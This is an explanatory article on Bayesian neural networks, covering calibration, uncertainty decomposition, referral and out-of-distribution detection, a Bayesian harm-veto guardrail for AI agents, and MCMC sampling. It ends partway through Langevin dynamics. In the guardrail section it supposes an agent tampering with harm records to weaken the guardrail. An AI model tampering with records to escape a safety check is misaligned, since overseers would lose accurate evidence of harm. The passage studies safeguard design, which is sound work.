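# Calibrated uncertainty from Bayesian neural networks, its value for reliability and the cost of sampling it

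## What is a Bayesian neural network, and what makes its uncertainty calibrated?

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights have a probability distribution instead of single fixed values. The weights are the adjustable numbers, often millions of them, that determine how a network turns an input such as an X-ray into an output such as a diagnosis. A BNN averages the predictions from many plausible settings of the weights. When the settings give different predictions, the training data do not determine the answer, and a user has a reason to distrust the BNN's prediction. The main drawback is the computation needed to find the distribution.

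Ordinary training produces only one setting of the weights. An optimiser starts from random weights and adjusts them until the network fits the training data. Given an X-ray, the finished network might output a probability of 0.9 for pneumonia. That number gives no information about what an equally accurate network, trained the same way from a different random start, would output for the same image.

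Such alternative networks are easy to produce. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 networks for each of 20 combinations of medical dataset and network design. Within each group of 50, only the random initial weights of the last layer differed. A statistical test could distinguish only two of the thousand networks from the most accurate one in their group. Yet the share of images on which at least two networks in a group gave different diagnoses ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. Some networks treated as equally valid may still differ in accuracy. In one ultrasound group accuracy varied by as much as 16%, and the test still could not rule out chance, so part of the ambiguity comes from having too few images to rank the networks.

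That explanation is less convincing for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 10,000 test images. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on it and on four other datasets. In one CIFAR-10 pool, accuracy averaged 86.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. Across the datasets, pools that varied only the initial weights often contained fewer near-best networks than pools that varied only the order of the training data, but their near-best networks disagreed more on individual inputs. The number of good weight settings is therefore a poor guide to how much their predictions differ. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return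 many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. They found that such predictors can behave very differently once in use.

### Prior, posterior and prediction

The Bayesian response is to keep all the candidate networks and weight them by plausibility. Let w stand for a complete setting of the weights and D for the training data. The prior, p(w), is a distribution that expresses how plausible each setting is before any data arrive. The usual choice is a bell curve centred on zero for every weight. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that the network with weights w assigns to the labels actually found in the training data. Bayes' rule combines the two:

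p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over weights after updating the prior with the data. The denominator p(D) is the probability of the data averaged over all possible weights. Dividing by it makes the posterior add up to one. Nobody can compute p(D) exactly for a large network, because the average is over a space with one dimension per weight.

To predict the label y of a new input x, a BNN averages the outputs of all networks, each weighted by its posterior probability:

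p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This average is the posterior predictive. Suppose that only two settings of the weights were possible, that the prior favoured neither, and that the first made the training data twice as probable as the second did. The posterior would then give the settings probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If the network outputs a probability of 0.9 for pneumonia with the first setting and 0.3 with the second, the posterior predictive is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7.

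Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe ordinary training as a crude version of the same calculation that puts all the probability on the highest point of the posterior. This does little harm when the data leave only one good explanation, or when all the good explanations lead to the same predictions. They argue that neither is usually true of large networks.

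With a real network the integral has no exact solution, and practitioners replace it with an average over S networks drawn from the posterior, as Sommer and Rügamer (2026) set out in *Position*:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) × [p(y | x, w₁) + … + p(y | x, w_S)]

The average counts every draw equally, since more plausible networks are drawn more often. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a family of algorithms that produce such draws by a random walk through the possible weight settings, designed to visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The walk uses only the product of likelihood and prior, so there is no need to compute the intractable p(D).

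Bayesian neural networks predate modern deep learning. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) traces the idea to David MacKay, who published a practical Bayesian framework for training networks in 1992, and to Radford Neal, who applied MCMC to them in his 1995 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

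An averaged probability of 0.5 can arise because the input is ambiguous or because the networks assign high probability to different answers. The first case is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. It appears as disagreement among plausible networks, and more data could reduce it. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) explains that the output of one network aims to capture the aleatoric part, the spread of the posterior captures the epistemic part, and the posterior predictive covers both.

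A standard way to separate them uses entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). It is 0 when one class is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at p = 0.5. (The unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat.) Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, split the total as follows:

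total entropy = average entropy + mutual information

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The mean entropy of the individual networks' outputs measures aleatoric uncertainty. The difference between the two measures epistemic uncertainty. It is the mutual information between the label and the weights, or how much learning the true label would reveal, on average, about which network is right.

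Two inputs can have the same averaged probability of 0.5 even if the networks agree on one and disagree on the other. If every network outputs 0.5 on the first input, the total entropy is 0.69 nats, each network's own entropy is also 0.69, and the mutual information is 0. If half the networks output 0.99 on the second input and half output 0.01, the total entropy is again 0.69, but each network's own entropy is only 0.056, which leaves about 0.64 nats of mutual information. The average alone doesn't distinguish these inputs, and relying on a single network would be worse on the second, because it would give a near-certain answer that half the other networks contradict.

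Depeweg and colleagues tested the split on a synthetic problem in which they controlled both the noise and the supply of data. They drew 750 points, most of them in three clusters, with noise that varied from place to place. The epistemic term was high in the gaps between clusters, where new data would help most. Total uncertainty did not single out those regions, because it also rose where the data were noisy. The networks had only two hidden layers of 20 units, so the experiment shows that the split can work but not how well it works at scale.

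For numerical predictions, the same paper uses variances. The total variance is the average of the noise variances that the networks predict (the aleatoric part) plus the variance of their mean predictions (the epistemic part). If half the networks predict 10 and half predict 14, each with a noise variance of 1, the aleatoric part is 1, the epistemic part is 4 and the total is 5.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the formulas suggest. Henning (2026), in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a coin flip. The outcome is irreducibly 50/50 to someone who has not measured the throw, but the uncertainty is epistemic for someone who has, because they can learn the physics that links throw to outcome. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly call the decomposition a modelling convention. They also report the criticism that mutual information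 can be low when networks disagree without being confident. If half the networks output 0.7 and half output 0.3, they disagree about which class is more likely, yet the mutual information is only 0.08 nats.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Whether uncertainty is of the right size is a separate question from where it comes from. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies, so that claims made at 90% are right about 90% of the time. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) traces the formal idea to work by Murphy and Epstein in 1967 and Dawid in 1982. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition for a classifier as

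P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

where confidence is the probability that the model attaches to its chosen class.

The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts test predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between mean confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Here is an invented example with 200 predictions, which happen to fall into three bins:

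| Confidence range | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 40 | 0.55 | 24/40 = 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 60 | 0.75 | 42/60 = 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 100 | 0.95 | 88/100 = 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.035 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.06. The model is slightly underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the other two. Taking absolute values stops these errors from cancelling across bins, but opposite errors within a bin still cancel. If the 60 predictions in the middle row consisted of 30 easy cases, all correct, and 30 hard ones, half correct, accuracy would be 0.75 and the gap would vanish, although 0.75 would be the wrong confidence for every prediction. Small samples, by contrast, inflate the ECE. In a bin of 40 predictions at a confidence of 0.55, even a perfectly calibrated model shows an average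 gap of about 0.06 by chance, so the gap in the first row is not evidence of miscalibration. The ECE also depends on the choice of bin edges.

A more basic limitation is that a calibrated model can be useless. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and a model gives every patient a probability of 10%. Its ECE is zero, but its predictions don't help a doctor distinguish one patient from another. Now suppose a second model gives a tenth of the patients a probability of 82% and the rest 2%, and the disease occurs at those rates in the two groups. Its ECE is also zero, so ECE doesn't show which model is more useful.

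The two models differ in test log-likelihood, the log-probability that a model gives to the true answers on unseen data, usually averaged over the test examples. Higher is better, but researchers often report the negative log-likelihood (NLL), for which lower is better. The first model has an NLL of 0.33 nats per patient and the second 0.14. The NLL for a single example is 0.01 nats if the model gave the true answer a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 nats if it gave it 0.01. As Guo and colleagues note, only the true conditional probabilities minimise the expected NLL, so distorting them cannot improve the expected score.

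The heavy penalty for confident errors is also a reason to average networks. On the second input of the earlier example, where half the networks output 0.99 and half 0.01, a network picked at random has an average penalty of 2.3 nats, while the posterior predictive of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.69. Depeweg and colleagues used test log-likelihood to judge whether epistemic uncertainty is better than total uncertainty for choosing which data to collect next. After 150 rounds of collection, the epistemic criterion gave the higher log-likelihood both on the problem with varying noise (−1.79 versus −1.92) and on a simulated control task (1.18 versus 0.57). Log-likelihoods of continuous quantities can be positive. On a third problem, where the two criteria behaved alike, the results were nearly equal.

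For numerical predictions, the counterpart of calibration is interval coverage, the share of cases in which a stated interval contains the true value. A 90% interval should contain it 90% of the time. Coverage has the same weakness as ECE, since a forecaster can achieve it with intervals too wide to be useful, so it means little without their width.

Guo and colleagues found that an ordinary 110-layer network's average confidence was well above its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, while a small network of an older design was close to calibrated. They also found that test error fell from 29% to 27% late in training while test NLL got worse. Wilson and Izmailov argue that networks are overconfident fundamentally because ordinary training ignores epistemic uncertainty.

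That argument is plausible, but overconfidence on average is only a modest reason to use a BNN. Guo and colleagues removed much of it on most datasets with temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a single number fitted on held-out data and needs no posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg add that more recent networks are often better calibrated to begin with. However, a posterior can show whether the other networks that fit the data agree on a particular input. Temperature scaling can't show this because it applies the same correction to every input.

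### What the Bayesian guarantee covers

"Bayesian" does not by itself mean "calibrated". There is a real guarantee, and it follows from writing the joint probability of weights and data in two ways:

p(w) p(D | w) = p(D) p(w | D)

The left side describes drawing the true weights from the prior and then generating data from them, while the right side describes starting with the data and then drawing weights from the posterior. Both produce pairs of weights and data with the same frequencies, so the true weights are statistically indistinguishable from a random posterior draw. Any region that holds 90% of the posterior probability must then contain the true weights in 90% of repetitions. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) states this coverage property as an average over the process that generates the data.

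*Bayesian Workflow* (2020) states that calibration holds when averaging over the prior, but not for any single parameter value. Suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 80% of the time and the other half land heads 20% of the time. Someone draws a coin, flips it once and sees heads. Bayes' rule gives an 80% probability that the coin favours heads, and over many such draws it does favour heads 80% of the time. But if someone repeatedly flips one coin that favours tails, every flip that lands heads leads to the same 80% claim, and the coin never favours heads. According to *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026), calibration also doesn't hold when averaging over the posterior, which matters to anyone who has one dataset and cares about the parameter values it favours.

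Calibration also requires the right prior. If only a tenth of the coins in the bag favour heads but the observer assumes half do, the claim made with 80% confidence is correct 31% of the time, even though the observer applies Bayes' rule correctly. An error in the likelihood, such as a wrong assumption about how often a flip is misread, would cause similar miscalibration.

These conditions are hard for neural networks to meet. A simple prior draws each weight of a network from a bell curve, and nobody believes that the real relation between X-rays and diseases arose that way. Sommer and Rügamer give a reasonable but empirical defence of such priors, which is that BNNs that use them have performed well in recent experiments. The guarantee also applies only to the exact posterior, and a finite set of sampled networks may represent that posterior badly. The calibration of a particular BNN therefore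 has to be measured on test data, and the result holds only for inputs like those in the test data.

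## How does uncertainty show when a prediction should not be trusted?

The probability a model gives its prediction is useful as a warning when there is an alternative to acting on that prediction, such as sending an X-ray to a radiologist. In selective prediction, the model answers some inputs and refers the rest to a person or a safer procedure. Which inputs to refer depends on how bad an error would be compared with a referral.

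### When to answer and when to refer

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and a referral costs r. If the model's preferred answer is right with probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. It is no worse than referral when 1 − p ≤ r, which gives the rule: answer only if

p ≥ 1 − r

With r = 0.05, the model should answer only when p is at least 0.95, but the user sees only the model's confidence, not p. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.97 on a group of inputs and it is right on 85% of them. It will answer them at an apparent cost of 0.03 per input, but the real cost is 0.15, three times the cost of referral. Underconfidence also wastes money. If the model's confidence is 0.90 and it would be right 99% of the time, the user pays 0.05 each to refer inputs that would have cost 0.01 to answer.

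A good ranking of the inputs does not prevent these losses. If every stated confidence rises but the order stays the same, more inputs pass the 0.95 threshold. Ranking is enough when the number of referrals is fixed in advance. A clinic whose specialists can reread 10% of its images only needs to know which 10% are most doubtful. With enough labelled cases, a user could also find the stated confidence above which the model is right 95% of the time, but this amounts to recalibration and may fail on inputs unlike the labelled ones.

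One kind of error is often more harmful than another. Suppose a missed disease has a loss of 1, a false alarm has a loss of 0.1 and a referral has a loss of 0.05, and let q be the probability of disease. The expected loss is q if the patient is declared healthy and 0.1 × (1 − q) if the patient is declared ill. Referral has the lowest expected loss when q is between 0.05 and 0.5, so the model needs to be well calibrated around both thresholds.

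For a BNN, the probability to use in these rules is the posterior predictive. The split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty matters because it affects how much a referral helps. If the specialist errs with probability h, the expected loss from a referral is r + h rather than r. A specialist may recognise a disease that was rare in the training data (epistemic uncertainty), but may do no better than the model on a blurred image (aleatoric uncertainty).

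### Risk-coverage curves

The risk-coverage curve shows how well a model's uncertainty separates its errors from its correct answers. Coverage here is the share of inputs the model answers, not interval coverage, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the confidence required to answer lowers coverage and, if the uncertainty is informative, lowers risk.

The 200 invented predictions used earlier to illustrate the ECE give three points on such a curve. Answering only the 100 most confident cases gives 50% coverage and 12% risk. Adding the next 60 raises coverage to 80% and risk to 19%, and answering everything raises the risk to 23%. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the risk would be about 23% at every coverage. If confidence ranked all 46 errors last, the risk would be zero up to 77% coverage.

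The curve depends only on the order of the predictions, so it can look good for a badly calibrated model. In the example, the top bin has a mean confidence of 0.95, so a user with r = 0.05 might treat the whole bin as meeting the threshold. Answering those 100 cases and referring the other 100 would give an average loss of 0.085 per case, compared with 0.05 for referring all 200. The curve also reflects accuracy, so a more accurate network can have the lower curve even if its uncertainty is less informative.

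*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) uses this design to compare Bayesian methods on medical images used to screen for an eye disease caused by diabetes. For each referral rate (one minus coverage) from 0 to 1, the benchmark refers that share of the images to an expert, starting with the most uncertain, and scores the model on the rest. It repeats the test on images like the training data, on images from a shifted distribution, and on a mixture of the two. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same task and explains that the test remains valid with unfamiliar images because a model with reliable uncertainty refers them early, so they do little damage to its score. Neither evaluation measures how accurate the experts are on the referred images or what their time costs.

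### Why ordinary networks grow confident far from the data

Referral works on unfamiliar inputs only if the model is uncertain about them, and standard networks can be most confident where they have no data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common design. A ReLU outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and within each region its raw class scores are linear functions of the input, plus a constant.

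Multiplying an input x by a growing number moves it away from the origin in a straight line. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the line eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from there every class score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have scores with identical slopes, which is very unlikely after normal training, one class gains an ever larger lead for almost every x. The softmax, the network's final step, turns that lead into a probability that approaches 1.

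Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the scores by a constant only slows their growth. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, since confidence is high on inputs far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also proved that networks whose scores depend on distance to the training points give all classes nearly equal probability far from those points. The overconfidence therefore comes from the architecture. Their remedy was to train ReLU networks to give equal probabilities on noise images, which is not a Bayesian method.

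Hein and colleagues' theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1. They note, however, that the same technique can in principle produce confident predictions within that range.

### What a Bayesian last layer changes

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) showed in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that a distribution over only the last layer's weights is enough to keep this confidence below 1. The argument for a network with two classes has four steps.

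1. The earlier layers, which stay fixed, turn the input into a list of features φ. The last layer computes a raw score w·φ, and the probability of the first class is σ(w·φ), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).
2. A bell curve with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ replaces the single setting of w. The raw score then has mean μ·φ and variance φᵀΣφ.
3. Averaging σ over this range of scores gives approximately σ(z), with z = μ·φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ).
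4. Far from the data, φ grows in proportion to distance. The numerator of z grows at that rate, and so does the square root in the denominator, so their ratio levels off.

The limit of the confidence is at most

σ( ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min) )

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean weight vector and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the variance of the weights in the direction where they are least uncertain.

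An invented example with one feature shows how much the confidence depends on the spread of the weight. The mean weight is 0.4 throughout, and the table gives the confidence as the feature grows.

| Feature value | Single weight | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| 25 | 0.99995 | 0.995 | 0.78 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.998 | 0.78 |

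With the narrower distribution, the theorem holds, but the prediction is still far too confident for an input unlike anything in the data. The theorem only guarantees a bound below 1, which is much weaker than a confidence of one half. In a follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, the same researchers, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), trace the remaining overconfidence to the variance of the score, which grows with the square of the distance from the data. If it grew with the cube, the denominator would outgrow the numerator, and confidence would fall to an even split between the classes. They produce cubic growth by adding to the trained network a random function whose variance is negligible near the data and grows cubically away from them.

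The original theorem also covers only two classes and relies on the approximation in step 3. Any Gaussian with some variance in every direction bounds the confidence, even if it is not a posterior, so the theorem is not evidence that Bayes' rule produces the right amount of uncertainty. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width of the prior in their experiments partly by rewarding uncertainty on random noise images, and then used scaled-up noise to test confidence far from the training data.

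Those experiments had mixed results. On noise scaled by a factor of 100, the average confidence of a two-class CIFAR-10 network fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, close to the ideal of 50%. But it also fell on ordinary test images, from 96.3% to 76.4%, which would mean many more referrals under a 0.95 threshold. With all ten classes of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a Bayesian last layer left confidence on scaled noise at 99.9%. An approximation over all layers, which takes more computation, lowered it to 55.6%.

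The gains were small on real images from another dataset. Researchers usually use AUROC to measure how well a method detects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are of a kind the training data did not contain. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, so 50% is chance. When Kristiadi and colleagues showed images of house numbers to a network trained on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian last layer raised AUROC only from 95.8% to 96.4%. But it added little computing time. Fitting it took 23 seconds, and predictions for the test set took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2. The all-layer method needed 151 seconds for the same predictions.

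An input can also be unfamiliar without being far from the training data. An X-ray of a disease missing from that data has ordinary pixel values, and the fixed layers may give it the same features as a disease the network was trained on. A distribution over the last layer can't reveal that mistake, and even an exact posterior over all the weights doesn't generally guarantee high uncertainty for such inputs.

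### Detecting unfamiliar inputs from small training sets

Epistemic uncertainty should matter most when data are scarce, because more networks then fit the data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) tested this by training on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST digits. It compared an ordinary network with a BNN of the same design, drawing 500 networks from the BNN's approximate posterior. The OOD inputs came from four other datasets: clothing, Japanese characters, letters in various fonts and handwritten characters from many alphabets.

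Both models can use the entropy of the prediction as an OOD score, so they can be compared directly. The table shows AUROC averaged over the four datasets and each model's accuracy on digits.

| Training digits | AUROC, ordinary network | AUROC, BNN | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, BNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 46.8% | 85.8% | 84.2% | 92.6% |
| 1,000 | 73.3% | 91.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
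| 5,000 | 79.4% | 95.6% | 97.0% | 97.9% |

With 500 training digits, the ordinary network was slightly worse than chance at telling digits from the many-alphabet characters, mainly because it was more confident about the characters. The BNN also classified more accurately, so part of its advantage might come from better training. That can't be the main explanation at 5,000 digits, where the two networks' accuracies were within a percentage point of each other but the BNN's AUROC was still 16 points higher.

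The advantage nearly disappeared on CIFAR-10, where both models were pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, and then trained on 5,000 images. Average AUROC for entropy was 90.5% for the ordinary network and 91.2% for the BNN. Mutual information, which measures epistemic uncertainty alone, reached only 68.7%, although it had nearly matched entropy on digits. Raina and Schmah attribute this low score to the simple bell-curve prior in the CIFAR-10 experiment. An ordinary network can also make up for its lack of a posterior by using a different score. With 500 training digits, the distance from an input's raw class scores to those of nearby training examples worked better in the ordinary network than in the BNN on two of the four datasets.

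These results don't show how an accurate posterior would perform, because Raina and Schmah used variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior by optimisation. Their distribution had an independent bell curve for each weight, and in the digit experiments they reduced the term that pulls the distribution towards the prior to a tenth of its standard strength. They also compared the BNN with one ordinary network, not with an average of several, so some of the benefit may come simply from averaging. Predictions took 0.03 to 0.12 seconds with the BNN and 0.002 to 0.03 seconds without it.

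### Abstaining in cancer diagnosis

*Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TRUECAM, a framework for distinguishing two types of lung cancer on microscope slides. It detects unfamiliar inputs and sets an explicit limit on errors. The network's earlier layers have fixed weights, and only the final layer is Bayesian. That layer is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, so Gillis and Trappenberg list the design among methods with a Gaussian posterior over the last layer.

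The error limit comes from conformal prediction, which isn't Bayesian. It uses the probabilities that the model gives to the true diagnoses in labelled cases kept out of training, and sets a cutoff that about 95% of them pass. For a new patient, it returns every diagnosis whose probability passes the cutoff. If both cancer types pass, the system abstains. The returned set contains the right diagnosis for at least 95% of patients on average, provided that new patients resemble the labelled ones. A poor model can meet that guarantee by abstaining often, so of two models that meet it, the one that abstains less is better.

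The Gaussian process layer raised accuracy per patient from 84.3% to 87.5% with Inception-v3, a standard image network. The full TRUECAM framework, at the 95% setting, reduced the number of misdiagnosed patients from 14 to fewer than 4 and abstained on about 15. Better uncertainty explains only part of this improvement, because TRUECAM also discards ambiguous parts of each slide, which improved accuracy by itself.

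Zhang and colleagues then mixed in an equal number of patients with other cancers, most of them bladder cancers, which can look very similar to lung cancers. Without a filter for these other cancers, the sets contained the right diagnosis for only 47.8% of patients, roughly as expected given that neither of the two possible answers was right for half of them. A filter strict enough to catch 99% of the other cancers also rejected 39% of the lung cancers. TRUECAM therefore uses a looser filter and abstains more often to compensate for the other cancers that get through. This kept the share of patients whose sets contained the right diagnosis close to 95% over a wide range of mixtures.

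The best signal for detecting other cancers depended on the network. With Inception-v3, the predicted probabilities worked better than the Gaussian process's uncertainty. With two larger networks pretrained on many kinds of slides, the uncertainty worked better, with an AUROC of 96.7% against 88.2% for one network and 98.4% against 75.0% for the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest that distance from the training data is more informative when the network has learned better features.

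*Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the study on June 23, 2026, with added tests on slides from a Hong Kong hospital and on cancers of other organs, according to Vanderbilt Health, where some of the researchers work. The 2025 version did not test how pathologists perform on the cases the system refers to them, so the system's effect on patients is unknown.

### Vetoing an action when one plausible theory predicts harm

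Selective prediction acts on an average over the posterior, which can hide a serious risk predicted by a theory with low posterior probability. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more cautious rule for AI systems that take actions. The rule blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory of the world gives it a probability of harm above a threshold. Scientist AI, a later proposal by Bengio and others, includes a guardrail of this general kind.

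A theory here is a complete probabilistic account of how observations arise. To build the cautious set, one ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior probability and picks a number α between 0 and 1. A theory enters the set if its posterior probability is at least α times the total posterior probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.

Suppose that three theories have posterior probabilities of 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08, and that they give an action a 1%, 2% and 90% chance of causing harm. The posterior predictive probability of harm is 8.4%, so a guardrail that compares it with a threshold of 10% would allow the action. A guardrail that uses the highest prediction in the set would block the action at α = 0.05, because the set includes the third theory, which predicts 90%. At α = 0.1 the set excludes that theory, the highest remaining prediction is 2%, and the guardrail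 allows the action.

The guarantee concerns the probability of harm under the true theory, i*. Let P(i*) be its prior probability, and let δ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If α < δP(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the largest P(harm | theory i) among theories i in the cautious set

The proof uses a general property of Bayes' rule. When the true theory generates the data, the inverse of its posterior probability does not rise on average from one observation to the next. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δP(i*). Because δP(i*) exceeds α, the true theory then always qualifies for the set, and the largest prediction in the set is at least as high as the true theory's. The proof does not require independent observations, which matters because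 an agent's actions affect what it observes next.

The assumptions are demanding. The true theory must be among the candidates, with a prior probability above zero, and it must be possible to number the candidates 1, 2, 3 and so on. Choosing α requires a lower limit on the prior probability of the true theory, even though nobody can identify that theory. If that limit is one in a million and δ is 0.01, α has to be below one in a hundred million, and a set that inclusive may contain a theory that rules out almost anything.

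The guarantee also assumes exact posterior probabilities. Sampling can easily miss improbable theories. For example, 100 independent draws have a 90% chance of missing a theory with a posterior probability of 0.001. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that approximating the cautious set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

The rule was tested on a small problem where exact calculation was possible. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options with uncertain rewards, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, which prevented most explosions but left the agent with little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. For values in between, the guardrail performed similarly to one based on the posterior predictive, sometimes better and sometimes worse, so the experiment shows no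 clear practical advantage for the cautious set.

The experiment also shows that limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

Even with an exact posterior, the data may not show which theory is correct. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit all observations equally well, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays equal to the ratio of their priors, however much data is collected. If an agent then hides some harm by tampering with the records, the data will favor the second theory over the first, even though the first describes harm correctly.

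Bengio and colleagues offer a partial solution. With a small enough α, both theories are very likely to stay in the cautious set as long as the records are accurate. If the correct theory treats tampering itself as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. If that attempt succeeds, the guardrail may be unable to block later ones, because successful tampering produces evidence against the correct theory.

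## How does MCMC draw networks from the posterior?

Every use of uncertainty described so far needs the posterior, or at least a representative set of networks drawn from it. The posterior predictive is an integral that can't be solved exactly, and approximating it on a grid is infeasible. With ten trial values per weight, a network of only 100 weights would need 10¹⁰⁰ evaluations, nearly all at weight settings that fit the data badly.

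MCMC concentrates its evaluations on plausible settings. It can do so because comparing a setting w with another setting w′ doesn't require the intractable p(D):

p(w′ | D) / p(w | D) = p(D | w′) p(w′) / [p(D | w) p(w)]

Both posteriors have p(D) as their denominator, so it cancels. We can compute the right-hand side by running the network on the training data with each setting. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, calls this reliance on ratios alone the defining property of Metropolis-Hastings, the algorithm the others build on.

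### Metropolis-Hastings

One update has three steps.

1. Propose a new setting w′ by adding random noise to the current setting w.
2. Compute the ratio above.
3. If the ratio is at least 1, move to w′. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio, or else stay and count w again.

This version assumes that the chain is as likely to propose w′ from w as w from w′. If it isn't, the ratio must be multiplied by the probability of proposing w from w′ divided by the probability of proposing w′ from w.

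To see why the rule works, suppose setting A has three times the posterior probability of setting B. The chain accepts every proposed move from B to A but only a third of those from A to B. Once it spends three times as long at A as at B, moves in the two directions are equally frequent, so the proportion stays at three to one. That time includes the repeated counts of a setting after rejected moves, so discarding them would distort the result.

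A network with a single weight is small enough to work by hand. Suppose it predicts y = wx, the prior on w is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the training data are two examples with x = 1, one with y = 1 and the other with y = 2. The noise in y has variance 1. Leaving out constants, which cancel in the ratio, the negative logarithm of likelihood times prior is

U(w) = w²/2 + (1 − w)²/2 + (2 − w)²/2 = 1.5(w − 1)² + 1

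The posterior is therefore a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 1/3, but the algorithm needs only U. The acceptance ratio is exp(U(w) − U(w′)).

Suppose the chain is at w = 0, where U is 2.5, and proposes 0.5, where U is 1.375. The ratio is e^1.125, or about 3.1, so the chain accepts. From 0.5 it proposes −0.5, where U is 4.375. The ratio is e^−3, or about 0.05. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.4. This is above 0.05, so the chain rejects the proposal and records 0.5 a second time.

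Each proposal requires one run of the network over the whole training set, but no gradient. The method's weakness is that it picks changes at random, with no information about which ones would improve the fit. In a large network almost any big random change makes the fit worse, so the chain has to take small steps. Because these steps go in random directions, they mostly cancel out, and a hundred of them typically move the chain only about ten times as far as one.

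### Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics uses the gradient to propose better moves:

w′ = w + (ε/2) ∇ln[p(D | w) p(w)] + noise with variance ε

Here ε is the step size and ∇ is the gradient, which points in the direction that the posterior rises fastest. The noise keeps the weights moving; without it, this would be ordinary gradient training, and they would settle at a peak. In the one-weight example at w = 0, with ε = 0.1, the gradient is 3, so the step moves the weight 0.15 towards the peak and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32.

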